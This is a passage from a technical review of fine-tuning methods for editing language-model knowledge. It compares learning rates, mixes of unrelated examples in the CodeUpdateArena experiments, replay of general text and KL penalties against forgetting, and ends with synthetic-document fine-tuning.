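The number of steps had little effect. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third. Gemma scored the same after seven passes over the text as after one. Small sets of edits behave differently, possibly because of the training mix. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the page addresses in these web collections were new, so most of the training text came from pages that earlier collections had already visited, and the model was retrained on much of what it already knew.

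The sweep covers one small model, and every run had the same length, so a higher rate also moved the weights further. The sweep doesn't show that 0.00003 would be right for 1,000 edits to a model with eight billion weights. Other experiments have varied the rate for code models, or selected it by how much a model retains.

### Learning rates for LoRA and for full fine-tuning

A learning rate is only meaningful together with the weights it applies to. In full fine-tuning, an Adam step with a rate of 0.001 moves each weight by roughly 0.001. LoRA applies the rate to the added matrices instead. In its usual form, the adapted matrix is

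W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor that the trainer chooses. B starts at zero and A starts with small random numbers. After the first step, W has therefore changed by α/r times the change in B times A.

In a rank-1 LoRA with α = 1 and entries of about 0.01 in A, a learning rate of 0.001 moves each entry of B by 0.001. Each entry of W then moves by only about 0.00001, a hundredth of the change in full fine-tuning. With α = 32, it moves by about 0.0003. The same learning rate can therefore move the weights by very different amounts, even between two LoRA runs.

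Dividing by r corrects for one of these differences. Each unit of rank adds another product to BA, and at the start of training these products all change W in roughly the same direction, so without the division their sum would grow in proportion to r. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the division makes the best learning rate approximately independent of rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that this holds only for some choices of starting values and scaling factor. For others, the best rate is inversely proportional to the rank. The same paper identifies one configuration in which a rate tuned for LoRA also works for full fine-tuning.

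As a rule of thumb, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and warns that people often forget to change it when they switch methods. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searches a higher range for LoRA (0.00003 to 0.003) than for full fine-tuning (0.000003 to 0.0001). Of its 1,008 planned runs on nine models, 38 failed to improve on the untrained model, and all 38 used LoRA at the highest rate.

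Pletenev and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 with LoRA, which corresponds to about 0.0001 in full fine-tuning under the tenfold rule. That is three times the best rate for Gemma, but the conversion is too rough and the tasks are too different to conclude that their rate was too high. They also used only one rate, which is a common problem in LoRA research. *Learning Rate Matters* re-evaluates nine LoRA variants because their reported gains over plain LoRA often come from experiments with fixed or barely tuned settings.

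The learning rate also complicates comparisons between training a single layer and training the whole model. For equal changes per weight, training all eight billion weights of Llama-3-8B moves the model about twelve times as far as training the single matrix that Yang and colleagues chose. When Fu and colleagues went from training one layer to training all of them, apparently still at a rate of 0.0005, efficacy fell from 75.7 to 12.9 per cent and specificity from 27.8 to 1.9. They conclude that small, targeted changes work better. But 0.0005 is five times the highest rate tested for full fine-tuning in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, so the rate may have caused much of the drop. Yang and colleagues give no learning rate for the full fine-tuning in their comparison, so the same doubt applies to their result.

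## Whether unrelated examples help: the API-update experiments

When Gangadhar and Stratos added unrelated facts to their training data, specificity on COUNTERFACT nearly doubled. Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with models that write code in *CodeUpdateArena*. They found that a few unrelated examples helped, but adding more lowered both efficacy and specificity. They also varied the training mix, learning rate and number of steps in the same setting, which few other researchers have done.

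### A function that gains an argument

Code models write programs that call functions from libraries. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers and the arguments they accept, and it changes as new versions come out. One update in CodeUpdateArena changes numpy.argsort, a function in the Python library NumPy that takes a list of numbers and returns their positions, ordered from the smallest number to the largest. The update adds an argument called reverse, which puts the largest first when set to true.

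The real function has no such argument, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the updates. Real changes would soon turn up in the pretraining data of newer models. The updates are therefore fictional, like COUNTERFACT's false statements. The dataset has 161 updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages, and 670 programming problems, with at least three for each update. Reference solutions average about 175 tokens, far longer than a COUNTERFACT answer.

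The efficacy test runs each program twice. The program must pass every test with the new function and fail at least one with the old function. A program that sets the new argument counts because it crashes with the old function, but one that calls argsort and then reverses the list by hand doesn't, because it passes both times. Many of the tests originally worked out the right answer by calling the updated function, so they could fail with the old function whatever program they were checking. After Liu and colleagues replaced these calls with fixed values, one untrained model's score on updates it had never seen fell from 20.0 to 3.2 per cent.

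For specificity, Liu and colleagues used 82 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and measured how the score changed across 25 of the edits. This tests general capability, but not whether the model still uses NumPy's other functions correctly.

For both tests, the model writes five programs per problem. Pass@1 is the average share of programs that succeed, and pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one program succeeds. A model with a much higher pass@5 than pass@1 can solve many problems but doesn't do so reliably.

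Liu and colleagues started each edit from a fresh copy of the model. To test it on one problem, they trained it on two other problems involving the same API update, so the test problem was not in the training data. Their "efficacy" is therefore closer to what researchers call generalisation when editing facts.

### Documentation and worked examples

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama, DS-Coder-v1 and DS-Coder-v1.5, three open models from 2023 and early 2024 with about seven billion weights each. These models are small and old by present standards. In one condition they trained on the documentation of the update, and in another on worked examples (problems with solutions that use the new feature). Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@5.

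| Model and training | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, untrained | 4.4 / 7.6 | 39.8 / 50.0 |
| CodeLlama, documentation | 4.3 / 7.3 | 28.8 / 45.9 |
| CodeLlama, worked examples | 22.9 / 37.6 | 17.0 / 37.1 |
| DS-Coder-v1, untrained | 2.9 / 5.2 | 49.3 / 79.3 |
| DS-Coder-v1, documentation | 3.1 / 6.1 | 40.0 / 74.0 |
| DS-Coder-v1, worked examples | 27.7 / 44.0 | 52.5 / 78.4 |
| DS-Coder-v1.5, untrained | 3.2 / 6.4 | 67.1 / 79.3 |
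| DS-Coder-v1.5, documentation | 3.6 / 7.0 | 56.4 / 77.3 |
| DS-Coder-v1.5, worked examples | 29.4 / 47.2 | 37.3 / 61.2 |

Training on worked examples taught the models to use the updates better than putting the documentation in the prompt did, which gave a pass@1 of 6.7 to 11.8 per cent. Training on the documentation taught them almost nothing that the test could detect, yet it lowered each model's HumanEval score by about ten points.

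In a small experiment within the documentation runs, Liu and colleagues trained DS-Coder-v1.5 for two, five or ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Its HumanEval pass@1 fell from 67.1 before training to 49.5, 49.4 and 56.4 respectively, and its pass@5 after training was 71.3, 68.7 and 77.3. Efficacy stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 per cent. Most of the damage had occurred after two steps, and the ten-step run did the least damage. This fits the early collapse and partial recovery that De Lange and colleagues saw in image classifiers, though three runs are too few to establish that pattern here.

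Efficacy on this benchmark also depends on general capability. On DS-Coder-v1.5, worked examples lowered the share of programs that passed the tests from 46.8 to 38.7 per cent. This share counts every program that passed with the new function in place, whether or not it used the new feature. The edited model used the update far more often but solved fewer problems. On COUNTERFACT, by contrast, even a badly damaged model can pass the efficacy test.

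### Six examples, divided four ways

The training set for worked examples contains two examples of the target update, each repeated c times, and two examples from each of r other updates, for a total of 2c + 2r examples. The standard setting is c = 2 and r = 1. Liu and colleagues then varied how many examples concerned the target while keeping c + r at 3, so that every run had six examples. They measured efficacy for these runs on 161 problems, one per update.

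| Model and mix (c, r) | Efficacy, pass@1 | Efficacy, pass@5 | Specificity, pass@1 | Specificity, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Coder-v1, untrained | 2.6 | 4.3 | 49.3 | 79.3 |
| (3, 0) | 30.4 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 77.0 |
| (2, 1) | 30.8 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| (1, 2) | 25.7 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 79.8 |
| (0, 3) | 8.3 | 18.0 | 51.5 | 79.1 |
| DS-Coder-v1.5, untrained | 2.6 | 4.3 | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| (3, 0) | 31.9 | 44.7 | 40.2 | 61.9 |
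| (2, 1) | 34.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| (1, 2) | 28.1 | 45.3 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| (0, 3) | 9.6 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 66.3 |

Replacing a third of the target examples with unrelated ones improved efficacy on both models. Pass@5 rose by 8.1 points on DS-Coder-v1 and 5.6 on DS-Coder-v1.5, but pass@1 rose by only 0.4 and 2.9 points. When unrelated examples made up two thirds of the mix, pass@1 was lower than with target examples alone, while pass@5 was slightly higher on DS-Coder-v1.5 and nearly four points higher on DS-Coder-v1. Unrelated examples may help pass@5 more because a model that has seen the same two solutions over and over writes five similar programs, which then succeed or fail together.

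Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 161 problems, the standard error of a pass@5 score near 45 per cent is about four points. Liu and colleagues tested whether each mix differed significantly from the untrained model, but not whether the mixes differed from each other. The results for the two models agree, which makes the benefit of a few unrelated examples more credible than either result would alone.

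The specificity scores on DS-Coder-v1.5 conflict more seriously. At pass@1, specificity fell from 40.2 to 37.3 and then 32.3 as unrelated examples replaced target ones, which suggests that the unrelated examples do harm. At pass@5, it went from 61.9 to 61.2 and then 63.8, and was highest, at 66.3, when all the examples were unrelated. On DS-Coder-v1, the mix made little difference to either score. Pass@5 alone would suggest that unrelated examples protect general capability slightly, if they affect it at all.

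The mix without any target examples lowered DS-Coder-v1.5's HumanEval pass@1 from 67.1 to 35.7, a loss of 31 points, compared with 27 points for training on target examples alone. Much of the damage therefore did not depend on the target update. Five steps on any worked examples from this benchmark seem to have been enough to cause it.

The same mix also raised efficacy, even though the model had never seen the updates it was tested on. On DS-Coder-v1.5, pass@5 reached 21.1, about the same as with the documentation in the prompt (21.7). The most likely reason is that the model learned the style of the benchmark, in which functions tend to have convenient extra arguments, and guessed some of them correctly. If so, a good part of the efficacy in the other rows may also come from learning this style rather than the particular update.

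### Larger values of c and r also add steps

Liu and colleagues also varied c and r one at a time, without holding the total constant. With r fixed at 1, the best value of c was 2. Additional copies improved efficacy by less and less, and lowered specificity. With c fixed at 2, the best value of r differed between models, but larger values kept lowering both efficacy and specificity. Liu and colleagues note that this differs from Gangadhar and Stratos' result.

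However, a larger r can change the batch size and the number of steps as well as the mix. Liu and colleagues set the batch size to eight or the size of the training set, whichever was smaller, and trained on worked examples for five epochs. These settings determine the number of steps, assuming that the last, incomplete batch of each epoch also counts as a step.

| r, with c = 2 | Examples | Steps per epoch | Total steps | Share about the target |
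|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| 7 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 22% |

Going from two unrelated updates to three doubles the number of steps while the learning rate stays the same. It also makes training less even, because the second step of each epoch then uses only two examples, and Adam moves the weights about as far as it would for eight. The sweep of c has the same problem. With one unrelated update, four copies of the target examples bring the total to ten examples, which takes ten steps instead of five.

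Extra steps could therefore account for some of the decline at large r. In the documentation runs, more steps didn't always do more damage, but those runs repeated a single text, so they may be a poor guide to training on a growing variety of examples. The runs with six examples all took five steps, so step count can't explain the differences between them. Their specificity results are mixed, so the evidence that unrelated examples harm general capability is weaker than it appears from the sweep of r.

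### Two models, two responses to the learning rate

Liu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01 on part of their data and chose 0.001 as a compromise between efficacy and specificity. For both DeepSeek models, training worked better than putting the documentation in the prompt only at rates above 0.0001.

Above that rate, DS-Coder-v1.5 showed the usual trade-off, with efficacy rising steeply and specificity falling, but on DS-Coder-v1 both rose. Liu and colleagues did not generally see such a joint rise, and they leave its cause to future work.

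One possible cause is the format of the answers. Before fine-tuning, DS-Coder-v1 had a HumanEval pass@1 of 49.3 and a pass@5 of 79.3, so it could solve most of the problems but often failed to. The HumanEval prompt asks the model to put its code between a pair of tags, and the worked examples use the same tags. Fine-tuning may have made DS-Coder-v1 use the tags more consistently, which would raise pass@1 without any gain in programming ability. This would fit with pass@5 hardly changing. Better formatting could also hide some loss of programming ability.

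Liu and colleagues report that even a learning rate of 0.000001 greatly lowered DS-Coder-v1.5's HumanEval score. This is harder to explain, because so low a rate should barely change the weights. They used LoRA with rank 8 and α = 1, on two of the matrices in each attention block. If the entries of LoRA's matrix A are about 0.01, each step at that rate moves an entry of the adapted matrix by at most about 0.00000001, and five steps move it by at most about 0.00000005. Weights in a model of this size are typically around 0.01, which is 200,000 times larger.

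Either the weights moved further than these settings imply, or part of the drop in score came from the testing procedure, such as a difference in numerical precision between the trained and untrained models. A run at a learning rate of zero would show which, because it should score 67.1 unless the testing procedure lowers the score. Until someone runs this test, the drop from 67.1 to 35.7 after training on unrelated updates may overstate the damage from training. Comparisons between the mixes are more reliable, because the same error would affect all of them.

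### Later experiments with API updates

Training on other updates also harmed general capability in a later experiment. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,000 examples of real API changes and trained models to rewrite old code for the new version, given a note about the change. They tested the models on CodeUpdateArena, whose updates were not in the training data, with the documentation in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 71.3 to 64.0 for DS-Coder-v1.5 and from 84.1 to 70.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

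The two models lost only 1.8 to 3.6 points when trained on the same material by reinforcement learning, with a reward for code resembling the correct version. The damage therefore doesn't depend only on the content of the examples.

DS-Coder-v1.5 lost about seven points in this experiment, for which Wu and colleagues describe 5,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, apparently for both kinds of training. It lost 31 points in the earlier experiment, where Liu and colleagues used five steps at 0.001. The tests differ, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but the much smaller loss after far more steps on unrelated API changes is another reason not to treat 31 points as the usual effect of unrelated examples.

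In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the much newer Qwen-3-4B, on many of the CodeUpdateArena updates at once, using 152 worked examples. For any one update, nearly all of the training data was therefore about other updates. Plain LoRA still reached an efficacy of 17.7 per cent at pass@1, compared with 15.4 for documentation in the prompt, and HumanEval fell only from 62.8 to 58.5. Evidently, training mostly on other updates need not ruin a model.

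Their lower learning rate may not explain the smaller loss. It was 0.00002, a fiftieth of Liu and colleagues' rate, but they also set LoRA's scaling factor α to 256 instead of 1. If the change to the weights in the first step is roughly proportional to α times the learning rate, their first step was about five times larger. They also trained more of the model's matrices. The smaller loss may instead come from the newer model, the greater variety of examples in each batch, or the way the tests were run.

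Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that penalises the model for preferring the old answer and steers training towards weights at which small changes matter less. It reached an efficacy of 20.4 per cent and a HumanEval score of 59.1. Its 0.6-point lead over plain LoRA on HumanEval, which they present as an advantage, is only one problem out of 164. At pass@5, plain LoRA scored higher, with 69.5 against 68.9.

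Other researchers have criticised the CodeUpdateArena benchmark. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CODESYNC* that invented updates may give a biased picture of how well models adapt. They built a benchmark from changes to 220 real APIs and found that models still struggled with the changes after training with any of five updating methods. Wu and colleagues found faulty cases in the public CodeUpdateArena data and corrected for them. With the documentation in the prompt, untrained DS-Coder-v1.5 solved 59.1 per cent of problems in their version and 50.9 per cent in Liu and colleagues' test, though differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap. Faulty problems lower every score, so they should distort absolute scores more than comparisons between training mixes.

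### Why the result differs from COUNTERFACT

Liu and colleagues kept all the target examples in their sweep of r, as Gangadhar and Stratos did, so the difference between adding unrelated examples and substituting them for update examples can't explain the disagreement. The proportions of unrelated examples also overlap. Unrelated facts made up 56 per cent of the COUNTERFACT training data, and r = 2 and r = 3 correspond to 50 and 60 per cent.

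The number of edits is a more plausible explanation. Gangadhar and Stratos' 10,000 edits came with 200,000 unrelated facts, whereas Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, so r = 3 supplied only six unrelated examples, from three updates. Six examples can't cover much of a model's programming knowledge, and in the experiments with invented biographies, the number of people covered from the old material mattered much more than that material's share of the mix.

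Even so, added examples can help when there is only one edit. In Gangadhar and Stratos' single-edit experiments, runs that included similar facts had much higher specificity than plain fine-tuning. Those runs also used prompt variants and computed the loss only on the answer, but these two changes together barely affected specificity in the 10,000-edit runs. Liu and colleagues, though, added only a few other updates and chose them at random, which may protect specificity less than adding similar examples.

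The two papers also mean different things by unrelated examples. On COUNTERFACT, most of the added facts were presumably true, so they trained the model on answers that should stay the same. In CodeUpdateArena, every unrelated example demonstrates another invented update to a function, so a larger r means more edits rather than more examples of behavior that should stay the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that these examples may help a model retain what it knows about existing functions, but it is hard to see how they could do so directly. The equivalent experiment with facts would try to preserve a model's knowledge of who governs Texas by teaching it false governors for other states.

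This explanation is the most convincing. It fits the damage that unrelated updates alone did to DS-Coder-v1.5, and the losses in Wu and colleagues' supervised runs. It doesn't explain why the same training didn't harm DS-Coder-v1, and no run in CodeUpdateArena tests it directly by adding ordinary code that calls real, unmodified functions to the training data.

The specificity tests differ just as much. COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts closely resemble the added facts, whereas HumanEval consists mostly of plain Python exercises that require the model to write a whole working function. Gangadhar and Stratos' added facts also did harm on a test of free writing. In the single-edit runs, their method lowered GPT-2 XL's fluency score from 626.6 to 557.0, while plain fine-tuning lowered it only to 607.1. Consistency with a reference text was 15.2 after their method and 40.5 after plain fine-tuning.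 The two papers' results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since added examples could protect neighbouring answers and still make the model worse at writing longer text.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, show how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ on code. They edited models to use the real replacements for outdated functions, one edit at a time and without unrelated examples. For each edit, they chose five code fragments that resembled the edited one but called other functions, and checked whether the model still completed them with the same call as before. After fine-tuning with AdaLoRA, the share of fragments completed with the same call fell from 99.3 to 49.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The same model's HumanEval score fell only from 46.9 to 36.6. Lin and colleagues argue that HumanEval is too indirect, and that a test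 of specificity should check whether the edited model still uses other functions correctly.

If unrelated examples had protected numpy.sort from an edit to numpy.argsort, Liu and colleagues' specificity test would probably not have detected this. A decline in efficacy at large r is less puzzling, because a model that gets worse at programming will also write fewer working programs that use the new argument.

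The published results rule out the difference between adding and replacing examples as an explanation, but they can't separate the effect of the kind of unrelated example from that of the kind of test, because both differ between the two papers. The extra steps at large r also add uncertainty. An experiment could separate these factors by training every model for five steps, adding either other invented updates or ordinary code that uses unchanged functions, and testing each edited model on both HumanEval and neighbouring functions.

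## How much general text is needed and whether it permits a higher learning rate

The unrelated examples in CodeUpdateArena were also edits, so they could do little to protect a model's existing behavior. Ordinary text avoids that problem. If a small amount of it preserves a model's other abilities, a trainer might be able to raise the learning rate and finish sooner. But most of the evidence comes from teaching models a new subject, language or task, and only two of the studies below involve implanting particular facts.

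Without general text, choosing a learning rate means trading learning against forgetting. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million weights and plotted the loss on the new material against the loss on pretraining text. Higher rates produced more learning and more forgetting. The best runs for each model form a frontier, along which forgetting falls only if learning does too. Changing the rate moves a run along this frontier, so general text could replace a low rate only if it shifted the frontier, giving less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

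The frontier also depends on how the model was pretrained. Models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimiser, had the better frontier when there was little pretraining data, but those pretrained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, had the better one when there was more. A good learning rate for one model is therefore a weak guide to the rate for another. The fine-tuning data covered mathematics, instructions and music, so the trade-off probably applies to edits too, but the particular rates don't.

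### One per cent of pretraining data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much general text a model needs. They write p for the probability that a training sequence is general text from the pretraining data instead of text from the new domain, so p = 0 is plain fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on twelve domains that included arXiv papers, legal texts and company emails. Each run used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens from one domain and one of five values of p, which makes 1,500 runs. They stopped the clock where the model did best on unseen text from the new domain, and measured the loss on pretraining text at that point. This formula fits the results:

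L = L₀ + A × D^β ÷ ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here L₀ and L are the loss on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct tokens from the new domain, and N is the number of weights. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each domain. More new text leads to more forgetting because training takes longer to reach the best point. A larger model forgets less, and adding general text has the same effect in the formula as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

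For arXiv papers, A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. With 41 million weights, 30 million new tokens and no general text, the middle term is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 ÷ 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1,523 × 175 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 0.62

Adding E brings the rise in loss to 0.68. At p = 1%, 1 + Bp is 6.44, which divides the middle term by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, and reduces the rise to 0.22. The table repeats this calculation for all five shares and for the smallest and largest models.

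| General text (p) | Rise in loss, 41 million weights | Rise in loss, 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that making general text 1 per cent of the training mix is enough to prevent most forgetting. For the small model, that share removes about two thirds of the rise in loss on general text. It hardly changes the lowest loss reached on the new domain, though training takes more steps to get there.

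This is surprisingly little text. With 32 sequences in a batch, nearly three steps in four contain no general text, and in one run the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of it by the best point. In the valley picture, giving general text 1 per cent of the weight instead of half would let the model move about a hundred times as far before the two slopes balanced. Since so little text is enough, most of the drift in plain fine-tuning is probably in directions that the new domain doesn't need.

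The benefit varies widely by domain. On mathematics problems, which look least like web text, B is 9,135, and 1 per cent of general text cuts the middle term by 96 per cent. On Wikipedia, B is 287, and the same share only halves the middle term. Of the twelve domains, Wikipedia is the closest to text that states an ordinary fact, so the rule of thumb may be too optimistic for edits.

No amount of general text removes the constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. They lowered the rate to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining, then fine-tuned at a constant thirtieth of the peak, more than three times the final rate. Training at that rate undoes some of the benefit of having lowered it, even on pure pretraining data. For the largest model in the table, E accounts for more than half of the forgetting without general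 text and nearly all of it with 5 per cent general text. If their explanation is right, general text can't fully replace a lower learning rate. They chose their fine-tuning rate from a test on one domain and one model, and the formula has no term for the learning rate.

Two more reasons limit how far these results apply to editing single facts. Even their smallest training set is tens of thousands of times longer than "The governor of Maryland is Wes Moore", and average loss on web text would barely change if a model named the wrong governor for every state. The 1 per cent figure is evidence about general capability, much like Gangadhar and Stratos's finding that a loss on Wikipedia text restored fluency. It doesn't show how much text would keep an edit about Maryland from changing the model's answer about Texas.

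### The cost in steps

General text takes up training steps even when it doesn't make learning any harder. If it fills a share ρ of the steps, the run has to be 1/(1 − ρ) times as long to keep the same number of steps on new material. A share of 1 per cent barely lengthens the run, while a share of 50 per cent doubles it.

Adding general text may also help the model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding the best share of web text lowered the loss on the new domain as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data would have. They had first tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for plain fine-tuning, so a poor baseline is unlikely to explain the gain. Code, which was largely excluded from the pretraining text,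 tolerated a smaller share of web text than mathematics or instructions did. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding general text also raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 per cent.

The gain was largest when pretraining had included none of the new material, which is encouraging for edits that add facts from after a model's cutoff. But Kotha and Liang measured skill in a whole domain, where general text can prevent overfitting to a small sample. An edit trains the model to memorise one answer, so overfitting to that answer is partly the aim. When Pletenev and colleagues added known facts to the training mix, the model learned new ones more slowly.

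### Fast training on Spanish without losing English

Replay means including old data, or fresh text of the same kind, when training on new material. Marek and colleagues varied replay and the learning rate together in their experiments, which trained models with six million weights on English and then Spanish.

Without replay, reducing forgetting meant using a lower learning rate and training for longer. With English text mixed into each batch, a high rate reached the same loss on Spanish in far less time and with little forgetting. This is the best direct evidence that general text can replace a low learning rate as a way to limit forgetting.

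The learning rate still matters when replay is used. In a second set of runs with replay, Marek and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning rates still reduced forgetting, as did a higher rate during pretraining. Replay improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

Replay also requires a model with spare capacity. The small model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English after pretraining on 20 tokens per weight, but not after 17,000. With a strong replay penalty, the overtrained models never reached the target for Spanish. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model can store two to four bits per weight, so a model with eight billion weights could store at least 16 billion bits. The name of a new governor takes perhaps a hundred bits, so capacity is unlikely to limit a few edits.

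Learning a new language also differs greatly from making an edit in other ways. The replayed text came from the same collection as the text used to measure forgetting, so replay protected the same kind of text that was tested. Random web pages would seldom mention the neighbours of a particular edit. A model this small also has few facts to lose. The result therefore supports a higher learning rate when the concern is general capability, but much less so when it is specificity among similar facts.

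### Self-generated text and the KL penalty

Trainers often can't replay the original pretraining data, because few developers publish it. Marek and colleagues generate a substitute with the model itself. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, give it only the token that marks the start of a document, and sample each next token from its predicted probabilities. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this produced openings that resemble a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script.

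They then train on

total loss = loss on new material + λ × replay loss

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be the ordinary language-model loss or a KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare all the probabilities of the model in training with those of the frozen copy.

Suppose the frozen copy gives two possible next words probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If the model in training still gives 80 and 20, the KL penalty is zero. If it has moved to 50 and 50, the penalty is

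0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

The ordinary loss pushes the model's probabilities around even when they still match the frozen copy's. If the replay text contains the first word, for example, the loss pushes that word's probability above 80 per cent. These pushes cancel out on average if the text was sampled from the frozen copy, leaving only noise, but on text from another source they don't cancel, and the model starts to learn that source. The KL penalty avoids both the noise and the drift on any text, because the model starts exactly at the penalty's minimum.

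Marek and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with the KL penalty when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Replaying pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3, with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting on general tests than no replay at all. Applying the KL penalty to either that data or text the model had generated itself almost eliminated forgetting. This is a reason to prefer the KL penalty when replaying ordinary web text to protect an edited model, especially if the text differs from the model's own pretraining data. However, this was their only experiment on a model of that size, and it didn't test whether the penalty permits a higher learning rate.

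### A thousand texts across fifteen tasks

Plain replay did less well in a test on a larger model. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on fifteen tasks in succession, mostly classification tasks such as judging the tone of a review. They added the same 1,000 general texts to the training data for every task.

They compared several ways of using these texts. One constrained the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. For each activation in the last layer, they calculated the mean and standard deviation over the 1,000 texts. They classed each value as high if it was more than one standard deviation above the mean, low if it was more than one below, and neutral otherwise. Training then penalised a value only when it left its original class. The table gives MMLU after all fifteen tasks, then average accuracy on the tasks. The untrained model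 scored 66.5 on MMLU.

| Use of general text | All weights, rate 0.000003 | LoRA, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 / 37.5 | 55.8 / 73.4 |
| Plain replay | 50.5 / 39.3 | 58.7 / 75.5 |
| Replay with KL penalty | 51.0 / 42.0 | 61.0 / 74.8 |
| Replay with activation classes | 60.7 / 74.1 | 65.3 / 75.1 |

Zhang and colleagues then raised the learning rate, threefold when training all the weights and tenfold with LoRA. MMLU scores fell towards 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four answers, without general text and with plain replay. With the activation constraint, they stayed fairly high. Plain replay of the general texts therefore didn't permit a higher rate here, but using the same texts to constrain activations did.

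Repetition of the general texts is a better explanation for the contrast with Marek and colleagues. The amount of general text can't explain it, since adding 1,000 texts to each of the fifteen tasks, which have 55,650 training examples in total, makes general text about a fifth of the data. With 15 epochs per task, the fully fine-tuned model was trained on each general text 225 times. Zhang and colleagues report that plain replay and the KL version reached a lower loss on the replayed texts than the activation methods but scored lower on MMLU, which is what memorising the texts would produce. Bethune and colleagues found similar damage when they limited the general text and fine-tuned long enough to repeat it many times.

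The number of epochs also stayed the same as the learning rate rose, so the runs at higher rates moved the weights further. The KL penalty may have done poorly partly because it was tuned less, as Zhang and colleagues tried three weightings for the activation classes but describe only one for the KL penalty. The classes may not matter much, since penalising the squared change in each activation gave almost the same MMLU score, 60.7, when training all the weights.

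Training on fifteen classification tasks changes how a model answers far more than an edit does. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply after one task with an unusual question format and later recovered, which suggests that some of the forgetting was confusion about format. The experiment is most relevant to long streams of edits, where a trainer might be tempted to keep reusing one small file of web text indefinitely.

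### Varying the rate within a run

A trainer without any general text can instead lower the learning rate only at the steps that cause the most forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* derives an upper limit on the forgetting from each step, which is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss.

The schedule in that 2026 paper keeps this limit roughly constant by using a low rate while the loss is high and raising it as the loss falls, whereas the usual practice is to lower the rate towards the end. As the loss on the Maryland edit falls from 6.9 to 0.69, its square root falls by a factor of about 3.2, so the rate could rise by the same factor. In principle the schedule suits edits, because the loss starts very high when an edit contradicts a fact the model has learned. But the derivation assumes the plain update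 rule, in which a high loss usually means a large gradient and a large step. Adam mostly removes the link between loss and step size, so the limit may not describe the runs in most editing papers.

### Web text alongside an implanted fact

The evidence closest to knowledge editing comes from synthetic-document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treat an invented fact as true. The trainer then fine-tunes the target model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

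Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning affects how a model processes text on any subject. They ran a model on random web pages before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few tokens. After training on false advice about baking cakes, this average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations during unrelated requests, the model produced text resembling the training documents.

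Such a trace is a failure of specificity in the strict sense, and it does measurable harm. When Minder and colleagues removed it from Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, loss rose on the synthetic documents and fell on ordinary web text. They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. Since every document concerns the same subject, the model can lower its training loss by always favouring that subject.

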